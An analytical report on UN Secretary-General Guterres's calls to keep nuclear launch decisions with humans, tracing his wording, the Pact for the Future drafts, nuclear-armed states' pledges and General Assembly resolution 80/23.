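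Guterres spoke to the eleventh NPT Review Conference on 27 April 2026, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The treaty's parties hold these conferences every few years to review how well it is working. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties*, he asked them to keep the promises they had already made and to prepare the treaty to evolve, because AI and quantum computing were adding to the nuclear danger. He said the treaty must ensure that "until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humanity never cedes control over their use".

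Guterres had previously asked for a principle, an agreement, or action by the nuclear-armed states themselves. Now he connected the call with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is already legally binding. He did not ask the parties to amend the treaty, which would be very difficult. A Review Conference normally produces a political document that interprets the treaty and sets out further steps. If such a document had included a sentence on human control, all five nuclear-weapon States would have agreed to it, but it would not have committed India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty.

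The Express Tribune's *UN chief 'disappointed' after nuclear treaty conference fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that the conference ended without a consensus and that Guterres expressed his disappointment on 22 May. The outcome is weak evidence of how the parties viewed his call to keep nuclear launch decisions with humans, because one unresolved dispute on any subject is enough to block a consensus text.

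In July 2026 Guterres opened the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, quotes him as saying there that in every high-stakes decision "machines can inform, but humans must decide". His examples were justice, healthcare and policing, so he was not repeating his call on nuclear weapons. If he applied the same rule to nuclear weapons, AI could help with warning and advice as long as a person made the decision. That would be hard to reconcile with avoiding all integration "at all costs".

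He also continued his separate campaign against autonomous weapons that month. Common Dreams, an American news site, quoted him condemning machines that take a life "without human control and judgment" as morally repugnant and politically unacceptable. He had used the same two phrases in the 2023 brief. He thus kept the same wording on autonomous weapons for three years, while he reworded the nuclear call almost every time.

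### The wordings compared

| Date | Key words | What the wording adds or drops | Link to elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | "human agency and control are essential for nuclear weapons" | A general principle about the weapons, with no mention of a decision | None |
| 26 September 2023 | "in control of and responsible for" | Adds the decision to use the weapons, and responsibility for it | Only through the occasion and the rest of the speech |
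| 7 June 2024 | "made by humans, not machines or algorithms" | Adds what must not decide; drops control and responsibility | Explicit: applies until elimination |
| 24 September 2025 | "must rest with humans" | Keeps the contrast with machines; drops algorithms | None in the UN's accounts |
| 26 September 2025 | "full responsibility and accountability" | Adds accountability; drops control and any mention of machines | One of several steps towards it |
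| 27 April 2026 | "humanity never cedes control over their use" | Brings back control; replaces humans with humanity | Explicit: applies until elimination |

The most important difference between Guterres's statements is whether they demand human control over the launch decision or only responsibility for it. In September 2023 he demanded both. At the same annual meeting two years later, on 26 September 2025, he demanded responsibility and accountability but not control. A leader could meet that demand by accepting full responsibility for a launch that a computer carried out under rules he had approved in advance. Guterres almost certainly didn't want to allow this, since he had told the Security Council two days earlier that the decision must rest with humans. But the 26 September version is the easiest for a government to accept.

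The June 2024 version is the hardest to evade on this point because it is about who makes the decision. The word "algorithms" also widens it to include systems nobody would call AI, such as a simple automatic trigger that fires when certain sensors go off.

The 2026 speech uses "humanity", which is less precise than "humans". The word suits a warning about our species handing its fate to machines. But individuals approve launch orders, and the phrase doesn't specify which people must stay in control or at what point.

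Whether Guterres mentioned elimination seems to depend partly on his audience. At the two Security Council debates on AI, in July 2023 and September 2025, he made the call as one item in a list about technology, without mentioning disarmament. The two versions that include the word "until" come from speeches to people who work on arms control. But he left the word out at both General Assembly meetings on elimination, where the rest of the speech supplied the context.

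The word "until" also let Guterres say who should decide on nuclear use without seeming to accept that anyone may use the weapons. In July 2023, by contrast, he wanted a principle which states should "never" withdraw, without suggesting that the need for it would one day end.

He also addressed different states each time. In June 2024 he called on "all countries" to agree, including the large majority that have no nuclear weapons. In September 2025 he put the duty on the states that possess them, each of which could comply by changing its own procedures without negotiating. In April 2026 he addressed the parties to one treaty.

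Some of these shifts in wording may not reflect a change of policy, because speechwriters vary their phrases and take less care than treaty drafters. The safest summary is that Guterres consistently wanted people to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A more exact claim needs to include the date of the speech.

### Who follows Guterres

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. In the first days of December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor, so no new Secretary-General could have taken up the call or dropped it.

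Under the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, states nominate candidates, who publish a vision statement and answer questions in webcast sessions. The Security Council then holds straw polls, in which each member secretly marks whether it encourages or discourages each candidate. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reported from leaked results that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the tenth poll on 30 November with eleven votes in favour and four against. Two of the votes against came from permanent members, either of which could veto her.

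Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* gives the results for three of her seven rivals:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

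A candidate needs nine votes and no veto, so none of the four had enough support. Nusseibeh had improved her position the most, since three permanent members had opposed her ten days earlier. *Business Standard* reports that the permanent members are divided on subjects including AI, the wars in Iran and Ukraine, and climate change.

The Council could still finish in time, as it did in 1996, when it chose Kofi Annan on 13 December after the United States had vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali. Guterres has refused to stay on as an interim after 1 January, according to *UN को नहीं मिल रहा नया बॉस!*, a report in the Indian newspaper Patrika. If the Council fails to choose a successor by then, one of the under-secretaries-general might run the organisation as a caretaker, some diplomats told reporters.

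Two of the candidates have worked on related issues. Grossi runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. Rodrigues-Birkett represented Guyana on the Security Council during the AI debate of December 2024, when Guyana's delegate objected to weapons that select targets without further human authorisation. That objection was about autonomous weapons in current conflicts and doesn't show where she stands on nuclear launch decisions. Because the call rests on Guterres's own speeches, his successor can repeat it, reword it or let it lapse.

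## What happened to the idea in the negotiations for the Summit of the Future?

The Pact for the Future does not call for keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons with humans, and the idea probably never entered a draft. No such clause appears in the passages on nuclear weapons, disarmament and new technologies in the first draft of January 2024, the revisions of 14 May, 17 July and 13 September, or the text that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September. The other chapters deal mainly with development, youth and UN reform, where a rule on nuclear launch would not have fitted. A clause could have been added in the revision of 27 August and removed by 13 September, but there is no sign that this happened.

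Guterres had recommended a treaty on autonomous weapons in the *New Agenda for Peace*, and the recommendation entered the first draft almost word for word. By September, states had replaced it with a promise to continue discussions and dropped the words "human control". If Guterres had also put the nuclear call in the brief, states would probably have had to negotiate over it, but they might well have cut it.

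### Who wrote the drafts

The President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia, as co-facilitators for the Pact. Their job was to collect proposals, write a text, listen to objections and rewrite it. Their governments were on different sides of the nuclear debate, since Germany relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent and Namibia has joined the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Co-facilitators are supposed to leave national positions aside, so their governments' positions don't show what either ambassador wanted.

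The co-facilitators held consultations on 13 December 2023 and invited written contributions from civil society and companies, according to the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Zero Draft*, a starting text that no state had agreed to. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports in *Co-facilitators Present Zero Draft of Pact for the Future, Roadmap for Talks* that they worked from more than 80 written submissions and from what delegates had said in December. Global Policy Forum (2024), which monitors the UN, counts over 500 further contributions from civil society and other groups.

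Leendertse and Gertze told governments that they "could not include every issue raised" in the document, and Leendertse said she had tried to stay ambitious while keeping political feasibility in mind. They had therefore chosen which issues to include before any state objected to the text. They could have left out a proposal on AI in nuclear command without any government rejecting it in the negotiations.

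The co-facilitators wanted all states to adopt the Pact by consensus, which at the General Assembly means without a vote. Leaders want a summit to show unity, so a government with strong objections can influence the wording by threatening to call for a vote.

### The text from draft to draft

| Version | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 January 2024 (sections 2.4 and 2.5) | Nuclear-weapon States to prevent any use, "including through mistake or miscalculation", reduce the role of the weapons and discuss further cuts | A binding treaty "without delay", banning lethal systems that lack human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law | Norms, rules and principles, through a multilateral process |
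| Rev.1, 14 May (Actions 21 to 24) | Drops mistakes, transparency and the role of the weapons; adds threats of use and a norm against possession | A binding treaty by 2026, banning systems that select targets and apply force without human control | "Robust mechanisms", such as norms, rules and principles |
| Rev.2, 17 July (Actions 26 to 29) | Adds less reliance on the weapons; drops possession, talks on strategic stability and further cuts | Urgent discussions to develop an instrument; no deadline, and no longer "legally binding" | Identify and address the risks |
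| Rev.3, 27 August | Some changes listed under Rev.4 may date from this draft | The same applies | The same applies |
| Rev.4, 13 September (Actions 26 to 29) | Drops reliance and all mention of the nuclear-weapon States | Discussions in an expert group, on an instrument of any kind; drops "human control or oversight" | Identify and address existing and potential risks |
| Adopted Pact, 22 September (Actions 25 to 27) | As in Rev.4, but without a reference to "concrete actions" | As in Rev.4 | "Continue to assess" the risks |

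The co-facilitators also weakened the language on the Secretary-General's brief, the *New Agenda for Peace*, over successive drafts. In the zero draft, leaders would "welcome" its recommendations, and in Rev.1 they would build on them. Surasky's *Pact for the Future Rev-2 (Part 3)*, a line-by-line comparison of the May and July texts, notes that by Rev.2 leaders would only "take into account" the recommendations.

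### How the nuclear passage lost its addressees

The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) follows the brief closely on nuclear weapons but softens its strongest demands. Guterres had asked states that possess the weapons to commit never to use them. In paragraph 80 of the draft, leaders would instead call for "steps to prevent any use", which is compatible with deterrence because a government can take such steps and still plan to retaliate. The co-facilitators also left out his proposal that the Security Council commit to punitive measures against any nuclear use or threat. They addressed the paragraph to the five "nuclear-weapon States", so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would have had nothing specific to do.

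Paragraph 80 was still the best place in any of these texts for a clause on human control. It begins "Pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which would have made it harder to read the clause as accepting the weapons permanently. It then calls on the five to take practical measures to prevent use by mistake or miscalculation, increase transparency, speed up disarmament and reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security strategies. A requirement that a person make any decision to launch could have come directly after the words about mistakes.

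In May, the co-facilitators removed the words about mistakes. In Rev.1 of the *Pact for the Future*, leaders would still call on the five to prevent any use of nuclear weapons, and now also any threat of use. But the text no longer mentions accidents, transparency or the role of the weapons, and it does not refer even indirectly to faulty warning systems.

Rev.1 went further on principle by proposing that leaders reverse the erosion of norms against the "possession" of nuclear weapons, along with their spread, testing and use. The zero draft had not mentioned possession, and neither had this part of the brief. All nine nuclear-armed states would be in breach of a norm against possession. The drafts don't record who asked for each change, but a government that wanted to keep its arsenal had no reason to request this one. Supporters of disarmament were evidently still winning some changes in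 May.

Rev.2 of the *Pact for the Future*, issued in July, had weaker language on nuclear weapons than the May draft. It dropped the word "possession". Leaders would now "prevent any erosion" of norms rather than reverse it, which no longer implied that erosion had begun. In the May draft, they would have reaffirmed that nuclear weapons pose an existential threat to humanity, but in July they would state only that a nuclear war "could pose" one. The July draft also removed the call for the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss strategic stability and work out further cuts in their arsenals.

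Rev.2 also contains new promises. States would rely less on nuclear weapons, which restored part of what the co-facilitators had cut in May, and would refrain from "inflammatory rhetoric" about nuclear use. The five would honour their security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. All states, "especially the nuclear-weapon States", would make every effort to ensure that the weapons are never used again. A clause on human control would have been compatible with these promises. Guterres had repeated his call on 7 June, between Rev.1 and Rev.2, but the co-facilitators did not add such a clause.

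By September the nuclear passage had become much more general. Rev.4 of the *Pact for the Future* doesn't mention the nuclear-weapon States in its action on nuclear weapons, and the promise to rely less on the weapons has been removed for the second time. Leaders recommit to the goal of total elimination and say they will honour security assurances, protect existing norms, and "take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war". All states make these commitments together, including the large majority that have no nuclear weapons. In the final days negotiators also cut the phrase "through concrete actions" from the commitment to seek to accelerate disarmament.

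Much of the remaining text came from older documents. The opening sentence, on the devastation that a nuclear war would cause and the need to make every effort to avert it, closely follows the preamble of the NPT, negotiated in the 1960s. The paragraph that calls removing the danger of nuclear war "the immediate goal" comes nearly word for word from the final document of the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, in 1978. The negotiators weakened that paragraph too, replacing measures to halt and reverse the arms race with measures to avoid one. The Pact also quotes the line that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985 and the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated in January 2022.

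Diplomats reuse such sentences because governments cannot easily object to words they have already accepted. But reusing old wording makes it hard to address a new danger. The texts from 1968 and 1978 contained no sentence on AI in nuclear command that the negotiators could copy.

The UN presented the Pact for the Future as a success, calling it in a summary the first recommitment to nuclear disarmament in nearly 15 years. The General Assembly passes disarmament resolutions every year, so this presumably refers to texts that nuclear-armed states also accepted, and to the action plan that the parties to the NPT agreed in 2010. The Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Adopt UN 'Pact for the Future'* highlighted the leaders' concern over the state of disarmament and their promise on preventing nuclear war. A government could cite that promise in favour of keeping humans in charge of launch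 decisions, but the Pact does not ask for this.

### How the autonomous weapons clause lost human control

Leendertse and Gertze copied the brief's recommendation of a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons into paragraph 88 of the zero draft, but called on states to conclude it "without delay" instead of by 2026. That wording sets no date by which anyone can check whether governments have kept their word.

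In May they restored the deadline and made the ban wider than the one Guterres had proposed. Under Rev.1, the treaty would prohibit any autonomous weapon that selects targets and applies force without human control. They dropped the word "lethal" and removed oversight as an alternative to control, so a government could not escape the ban merely by having an officer watch the system. The ban would also apply even to weapons that could comply with humanitarian law. This was the strongest requirement for human control in the negotiations, though it would still not have covered a nuclear missile whose target had been chosen in advance.

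Two months later, Rev.2 dropped the commitment to a treaty. States would instead "advance with urgency discussions" through the existing talks to develop "an instrument", which could be a treaty but also a political declaration or a code of conduct. The text still described the weapons of concern as operating "without human control or oversight", but states would now address the risk they posed instead of banning them.

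That description had disappeared by 13 September. Rev.4 refers the subject to the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group is to work towards an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That wording comes from the mandate the convention's parties gave the group in November 2023, so on this point the leaders promised little more than to continue their diplomats' existing work. The group decides by consensus, so a single objecting government can hold up a result. Negotiators added that humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons systems. That includes nuclear weapons, but it doesn't settle whether a person must make the decision to use them.

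The United Nations' adopted *Pact for the Future* keeps the Rev.4 wording in Action 27. It does not include the Secretary-General's deadline, his binding treaty or the phrase "human control", but he welcomed the provisions that remained. Stop Killer Robots quotes him telling the summit after the adoption that new technologies, including AI, were developing "in a moral and legal vacuum", and that the Pact contained steps to govern the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign still insisted on a legally binding instrument.

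Unlike the nuclear call, this clause was in the brief and had the support of an international campaign and many governments. These advantages were enough to get it into the first draft and strengthen it in the second, but not to keep it in the text.

A clause on nuclear launch might not have failed in the same way. A ban on autonomous weapons would restrict systems that several armed forces are developing, while a rule that humans decide on nuclear use would require little change from most nuclear-armed states, since none is known to have given the decision to a machine or to want to. But governments that accepted the rule in a UN text would have invited questions about how they command their forces, a subject they tend to guard more closely than any other.

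### What was left on military AI

States could also have pursued human control of nuclear launch through broader rules on military AI. In paragraph 89 of the zero draft, states would commit to developing "norms, rules and principles" for military AI, as Guterres had recommended in the brief.

Rev.1 kept norms, rules and principles as examples of the "robust mechanisms" that states would establish for military AI over its whole life cycle. Rev.2 dropped the norms. Under it, states would identify and address the risks of military AI and look for ways to harness its opportunities, and Rev.4 is very similar. In the adopted Pact, states will only "continue to assess" the risks and possible opportunities. Unlike addressing a risk, assessing it requires a government only to study it, and the word "continue" implies that governments are already doing so.

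That last change was part of a larger cut in the nine days before the summit. Rev.4 still had a separate action on the misuse of digital technologies, with paragraphs on how international law applies in cyberspace, voluntary norms for states, and attacks against critical infrastructure. The negotiators moved the sentence on military AI and a reworded promise to cooperate on closing digital divides into the action on new technologies, and dropped the rest from the peace and security chapter of the final Pact.

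The wording on a possible special session of the General Assembly on disarmament changed in much the same way. In Rev.1 and Rev.2, leaders would recommend that the Assembly hold one. In Rev.4, they would recommend that it start preparing for one, and in the Pact they recommended that it "pursue work that could support preparation". Such a session might have been another place to raise AI in nuclear command.

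Although some passages on weapons became weaker, Rev.2 added a promise to develop measures against biological weapons, "including possible legally-binding measures", which remains in the Pact. States had accepted almost the same words in December 2022, when they set up a working group under the Biological Weapons Convention. The commitments on biological and autonomous weapons differ greatly in strength, but negotiators took the language of both from mandates that governments had already agreed to. Human control of nuclear decisions had no such mandate in September 2024.

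### Silence, a late amendment and adoption

On 27 August the co-facilitators placed Rev.3 under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. Their letter, published by the United Nations (2024), gave governments until 1 p.m. on 3 September. By then Thomas Zahneisen, Germany's deputy ambassador, was standing in for Leendertse and worked with Gertze on the last stage.

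States broke the silence. IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* reports that by mid-August several delegations had objected to 20 paragraphs of the Declaration on Future Generations, one of the two texts that states planned to attach to the Pact. For the Pact itself, the clearest evidence that states broke silence is that the co-facilitators issued Rev.4 ten days after the deadline. Breaking silence shows only that a state wanted changes somewhere in a long document, not that anyone objected to the passages on nuclear weapons, let alone raised AI in nuclear command.

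On the day the Pact was adopted, Russia proposed an amendment to add that intergovernmental decisions must guide the UN and that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The amendment did not concern nuclear weapons or AI. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, asked the General Assembly to take no action on it. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and Russia and North Korea were among the seven. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, as resolution 79/1, according to the UN's *Pact for the Future* document.

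The vote helps explain why the Pact has no clause on human control. It shows that the majority was willing to publicly overrule a nuclear-armed state rather than reopen the whole package, so one government's objection was not enough by itself to block a provision. But the 143 states were defending a text from which negotiators had already removed most of what nuclear-armed states would dislike. They might not have taken the same risk for a new sentence on nuclear command.

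Leaders will review the Pact at the start of the Assembly's eighty-third session, in September 2028. Under the zero draft, states would have reviewed their progress two years earlier.

### Why the Pact has no clause on human control

The documents best support the explanation that the co-facilitators worked from the policy brief, *New Agenda for Peace*, which didn't contain the call. Their paragraphs on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and military AI in the zero draft all follow the brief's recommendations, in places word for word. Guterres had made the call in speeches, which a drafter working from the UN's written recommendations could easily miss. This explanation is still an inference, because neither co-facilitator has said why the call was left out. They could also have known of the speeches and decided that the idea did not belong in the Pact.

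Perhaps no government or organisation proposed a clause on human control of nuclear launch. No known submission to the summit process asks for such control, but this is weak evidence, because states and groups of states made more than 80 submissions, others made over 500, and delegates may have proposed more in closed meetings. In its submission, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a leading disarmament group, argued from the effects of nuclear weapons on survival, the environment, food, health and the economy, and from the treaty that prohibits them. If other groups had similar priorities, the Secretary-General may have been the call's only advocate in the negotiations, and he could speak for it but had no seat among the states.

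The drafts are consistent with resistance by the nuclear-weapon States. Between May and September the text lost its references to possession, further cuts, strategic talks and reliance on nuclear weapons, and finally to the five states themselves. It is hard to see who else would have wanted all of these changes. But the changes concern disarmament commitments, and there is no record that anyone proposed a clause on human control, or seemed likely to, for the five to resist. The five also had different interests. The United States, Britain and France had pledged human control in 2022 and could have supported a clause that put pressure on Russia and China to do the same. Resistance may have had an indirect effect, if delegations that would have liked a clause saved their effort for commitments that were already under attack. The drafts can't confirm this or rule it out.

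The least supported explanation considered here is that disarmament advocates feared a rule on who launches nuclear weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate. Rev.1 contained a norm against possession, which shows that some states wanted to go further than managing the risk. A sentence on how to decide on a launch would have been hard to reconcile with that norm. However, no document from the negotiations records this fear, and other evidence counts against it. The zero draft, Rev.1 and Rev.2 all contain measures that apply "pending" total elimination, and the twelve states behind the disarmament draft of October 2024 also made demands about how nuclear forces operate in the meantime.

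Negotiators may instead have left the matter to other forums. Su and Chernavski (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, find that no framework deals specifically with AI and nuclear weapons, and that existing initiatives have concentrated on human control over nuclear decisions. So governments were discussing the idea elsewhere while they negotiated the Pact. However, the Pact names the forum where states are taking up autonomous weapons, but names none for AI in nuclear command. The timing also counts against this explanation. A military AI summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that September calling for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, the news site SpaceWar reported, but by then the Pact had gone through four drafts without a known clause on the subject. China did not sign the Seoul text and Russia had not been invited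 to the summit, so the text could not replace a commitment by all UN members.

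## What have nuclear-armed states promised, and how have they voted?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans keep control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. The United States, the United Kingdom and France did so in 2022, about a year before Guterres first made his call in July 2023. The known statements by China, Russia, India and Pakistan all came after it, and no statement by Israel or North Korea is known. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted on a demand for human control over nuclear command systems, and none of the nine supported it.

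Most of the wordings below come from the Arms Control Association's factsheet, which quotes the governments' own documents.

| Date | Who | Occasion | What they stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | Joint paper for the NPT Review Conference | Human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
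| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action |
| 18 July 2023 | Guterres | Security Council debate on AI | First known instance of the call |
| September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States, United Kingdom, France and Pakistan | Seoul summit on military AI | Repeats the August 2022 formula |
| 16 November 2024 | China, United States | Meeting of Xi Jinping and Joe Biden | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
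| After December 2024 | Pakistan | Comment on a General Assembly resolution | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2025 | China | White paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| February 2026 | India | Conference on Disarmament | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | United States | National report to the NPT Review Conference | A human "in the loop", "in all cases" |
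| May 2026 | Russia | National report to the NPT Review Conference | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" |

### The three governments that spoke before Guterres

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, proposed the idea before any of these governments adopted it. In January 2021 it recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China on how AI affects stability in a crisis.

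The British government wrote in June 2022 that it would maintain political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This pledge leaves it free to use AI in those systems but requires elected leaders to keep control of the weapons. It strongly encouraged other nuclear-armed states to make the same pledge.

Two months later, Britain, the United States and France presented a joint commitment to human control at the NPT Review Conference. They described it as consistent with "long-standing policy", so it recorded an existing practice rather than setting a new limit. It covers only actions that are "critical" to informing a leader, making the decision and carrying out the order. That October, Joe Biden's administration included a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review, covering the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

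The United States then tried to get others to accept the formula. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines for armed forces. The original draft asked governments to maintain human control over the same nuclear actions, but the current version omits that line, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by the Arms Control Association's director (Kimball, 2026). Kimball does not explain why the United States dropped the line.

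China and Russia were the two nuclear-weapon States that had not pledged to keep nuclear launch decisions with humans. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that the State Department official Paul Dean said at a press briefing on 2 May 2024 that Washington would welcome the same declaration from both.

### Seoul, and what China has accepted

In September 2024 a summit in Seoul, part of a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), took the three governments' formula to a much larger group of states. Its "Blueprint for Action" called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, and the rest of the nuclear sentence repeats the 2022 paper almost exactly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, counts 60 signatories. Most of them have no nuclear weapons and so gave up nothing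 by signing. Apart from the original three, Pakistan is the only nuclear-armed state known to have endorsed the text.

Nearly 100 countries took part in the summit, including China, which did not sign the blueprint. China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment (*Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). The blueprint covers military AI as a whole, so China may have objected to something other than the passage on nuclear weapons. AFP found no penalty in the text for states that break it.

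Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also discussed the need to consider risks carefully when developing military AI. Their pledge on nuclear weapons was narrower than the Seoul sentence because it covered only the decision, not the actions that inform it or carry it out. That difference might explain why China accepted this pledge but not the Seoul text, but Beijing has not confirmed this.

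China's white paper of November 2025 is weaker evidence than the 2024 statement, which is still China's clearest. The government wrote in the white paper that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. In a paper on arms control, those systems presumably include nuclear missiles, but the sentence doesn't name them or refer to a decision to use them. The Arms Control Association counts it among China's commitments.

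### Russia's late and general statement

Russia appears to have been the last of the five nuclear-weapon States to say publicly how people control its nuclear forces. In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, it wrote that it ensures human involvement and judgment play a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", and that its highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. Kimball also quotes a sentence in which Russia calls this approach "an immutable constant" amid technological progress. The Arms Control Association's English version is an unofficial machine translation, so its exact wording is not very reliable.

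Like the three Western governments in 2022, Russia described this as its existing practice. But it spoke of nuclear weapons as a whole and, in the quoted sentences, mentioned neither AI nor the decision to launch, so readers have to infer that the statement covers both.

Russia had explained its caution about such language in an earlier comment on military AI, submitted in response to General Assembly resolution 79/239. It called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and held that the human decision-maker is responsible for using force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" or "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia was willing to describe its own practice in general terms but did not want other states to hold it to terms they might interpret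 differently.

### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, repeated the idea on behalf of India's government at the General Assembly's First Committee in October. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), he acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and endorsed the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Misri's statement is the firmer of the two because Tewari said only that humans should decide, not that they would.

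Pakistan has not described its own procedures as directly. In its comment on resolution 79/239, it noted that some states had publicly committed to human control and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". Its own commitment rests on that support together with its endorsement of the Seoul blueprint.

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about who would decide to use them would come close to confirming it. North Korea speaks openly about its arsenal but resists discussing it at the UN. On 30 October 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that no resolution there should question its right to nuclear weapons, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He was objecting to paragraphs on disarmament and nuclear testing. His remarks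 don't show who or what would decide on a launch in North Korea.

### Has the Trump administration changed the American position?

The Trump administration has kept the pledge and reworded it slightly. Its 2026 national report commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Biden's 2022 review used nearly the same words but covered only "all actions critical to" those decisions. The new version drops that limit and adds "in all cases", so on paper it is at least as strong.

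The larger change is that Washington is doing less to persuade others. Kimball reports that diplomacy around the Political Declaration has stalled during Donald Trump's second term, as the administration tries to speed up the military use of AI. STRATCOM, the US nuclear command, is part of that push. Its commander told a congressional committee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret large streams of data. His predecessor had argued in October 2024, under Biden, that advanced AI gives the United States a "decision advantage" and improves deterrence.

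STRATCOM's growing use of AI does not by itself break the pledge, which requires people to stay involved in informing the President but does not forbid software from helping them. As that use grows, it matters more what counts as staying involved, which the administration has not defined.

### What the General Assembly demanded

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which deals specifically with AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. Mexico led the work on the draft, known as L.56. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the original sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. Bolivia and Brazil were among the states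 that joined later. None of these eight states has nuclear weapons.

Mexico's delegate told the First Committee that consultations had begun in July 2025 and that the draft reflected the proposals other delegations had made. He said the draft would cost the UN nothing and create no new mechanism or process.

In the preamble, the sponsors warned that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, distort the information around a decision and shorten the time for a response, particularly at the moment of launch. They also cited technical limits of AI systems, including malfunctions, biased training data and hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact). They feared that either problem could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

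Four operative paragraphs follow in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025):

- **Paragraph 1.** The Assembly "demands" that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, people keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI in them.
- **Paragraph 2.** It urges nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines affirming this control and putting it into operation. These policies should state that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The states should also voluntarily inform relevant forums about their measures, as far as national security allows.
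- **Paragraph 3.** It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums.
- **Paragraph 4.** It places the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026.

"Demands" is about the strongest word the Assembly uses, but the resolution is still a recommendation. It is also broader than the statement by Biden and Xi, because it asks for control of the systems around the decision to use nuclear weapons as well as the decision itself. Paragraph 2 is closer to their statement because it deals with systems that might start a decision on their own.

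### The count

The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia requested recorded votes, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors UN disarmament meetings. States voted on the whole text, and separately on the paragraph about AI's technical limits and on the follow-up agenda item. The First Committee voted on 31 October and the full General Assembly a month later.

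| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, AI's technical limits | 94 | 8 | 47 |
| Committee, follow-up agenda item | 101 | 7 | 43 |
| Committee, whole text | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| Plenary, AI's technical limits | 104 | 7 | 47 |
| Plenary, follow-up agenda item | 104 | 8 | 44 |
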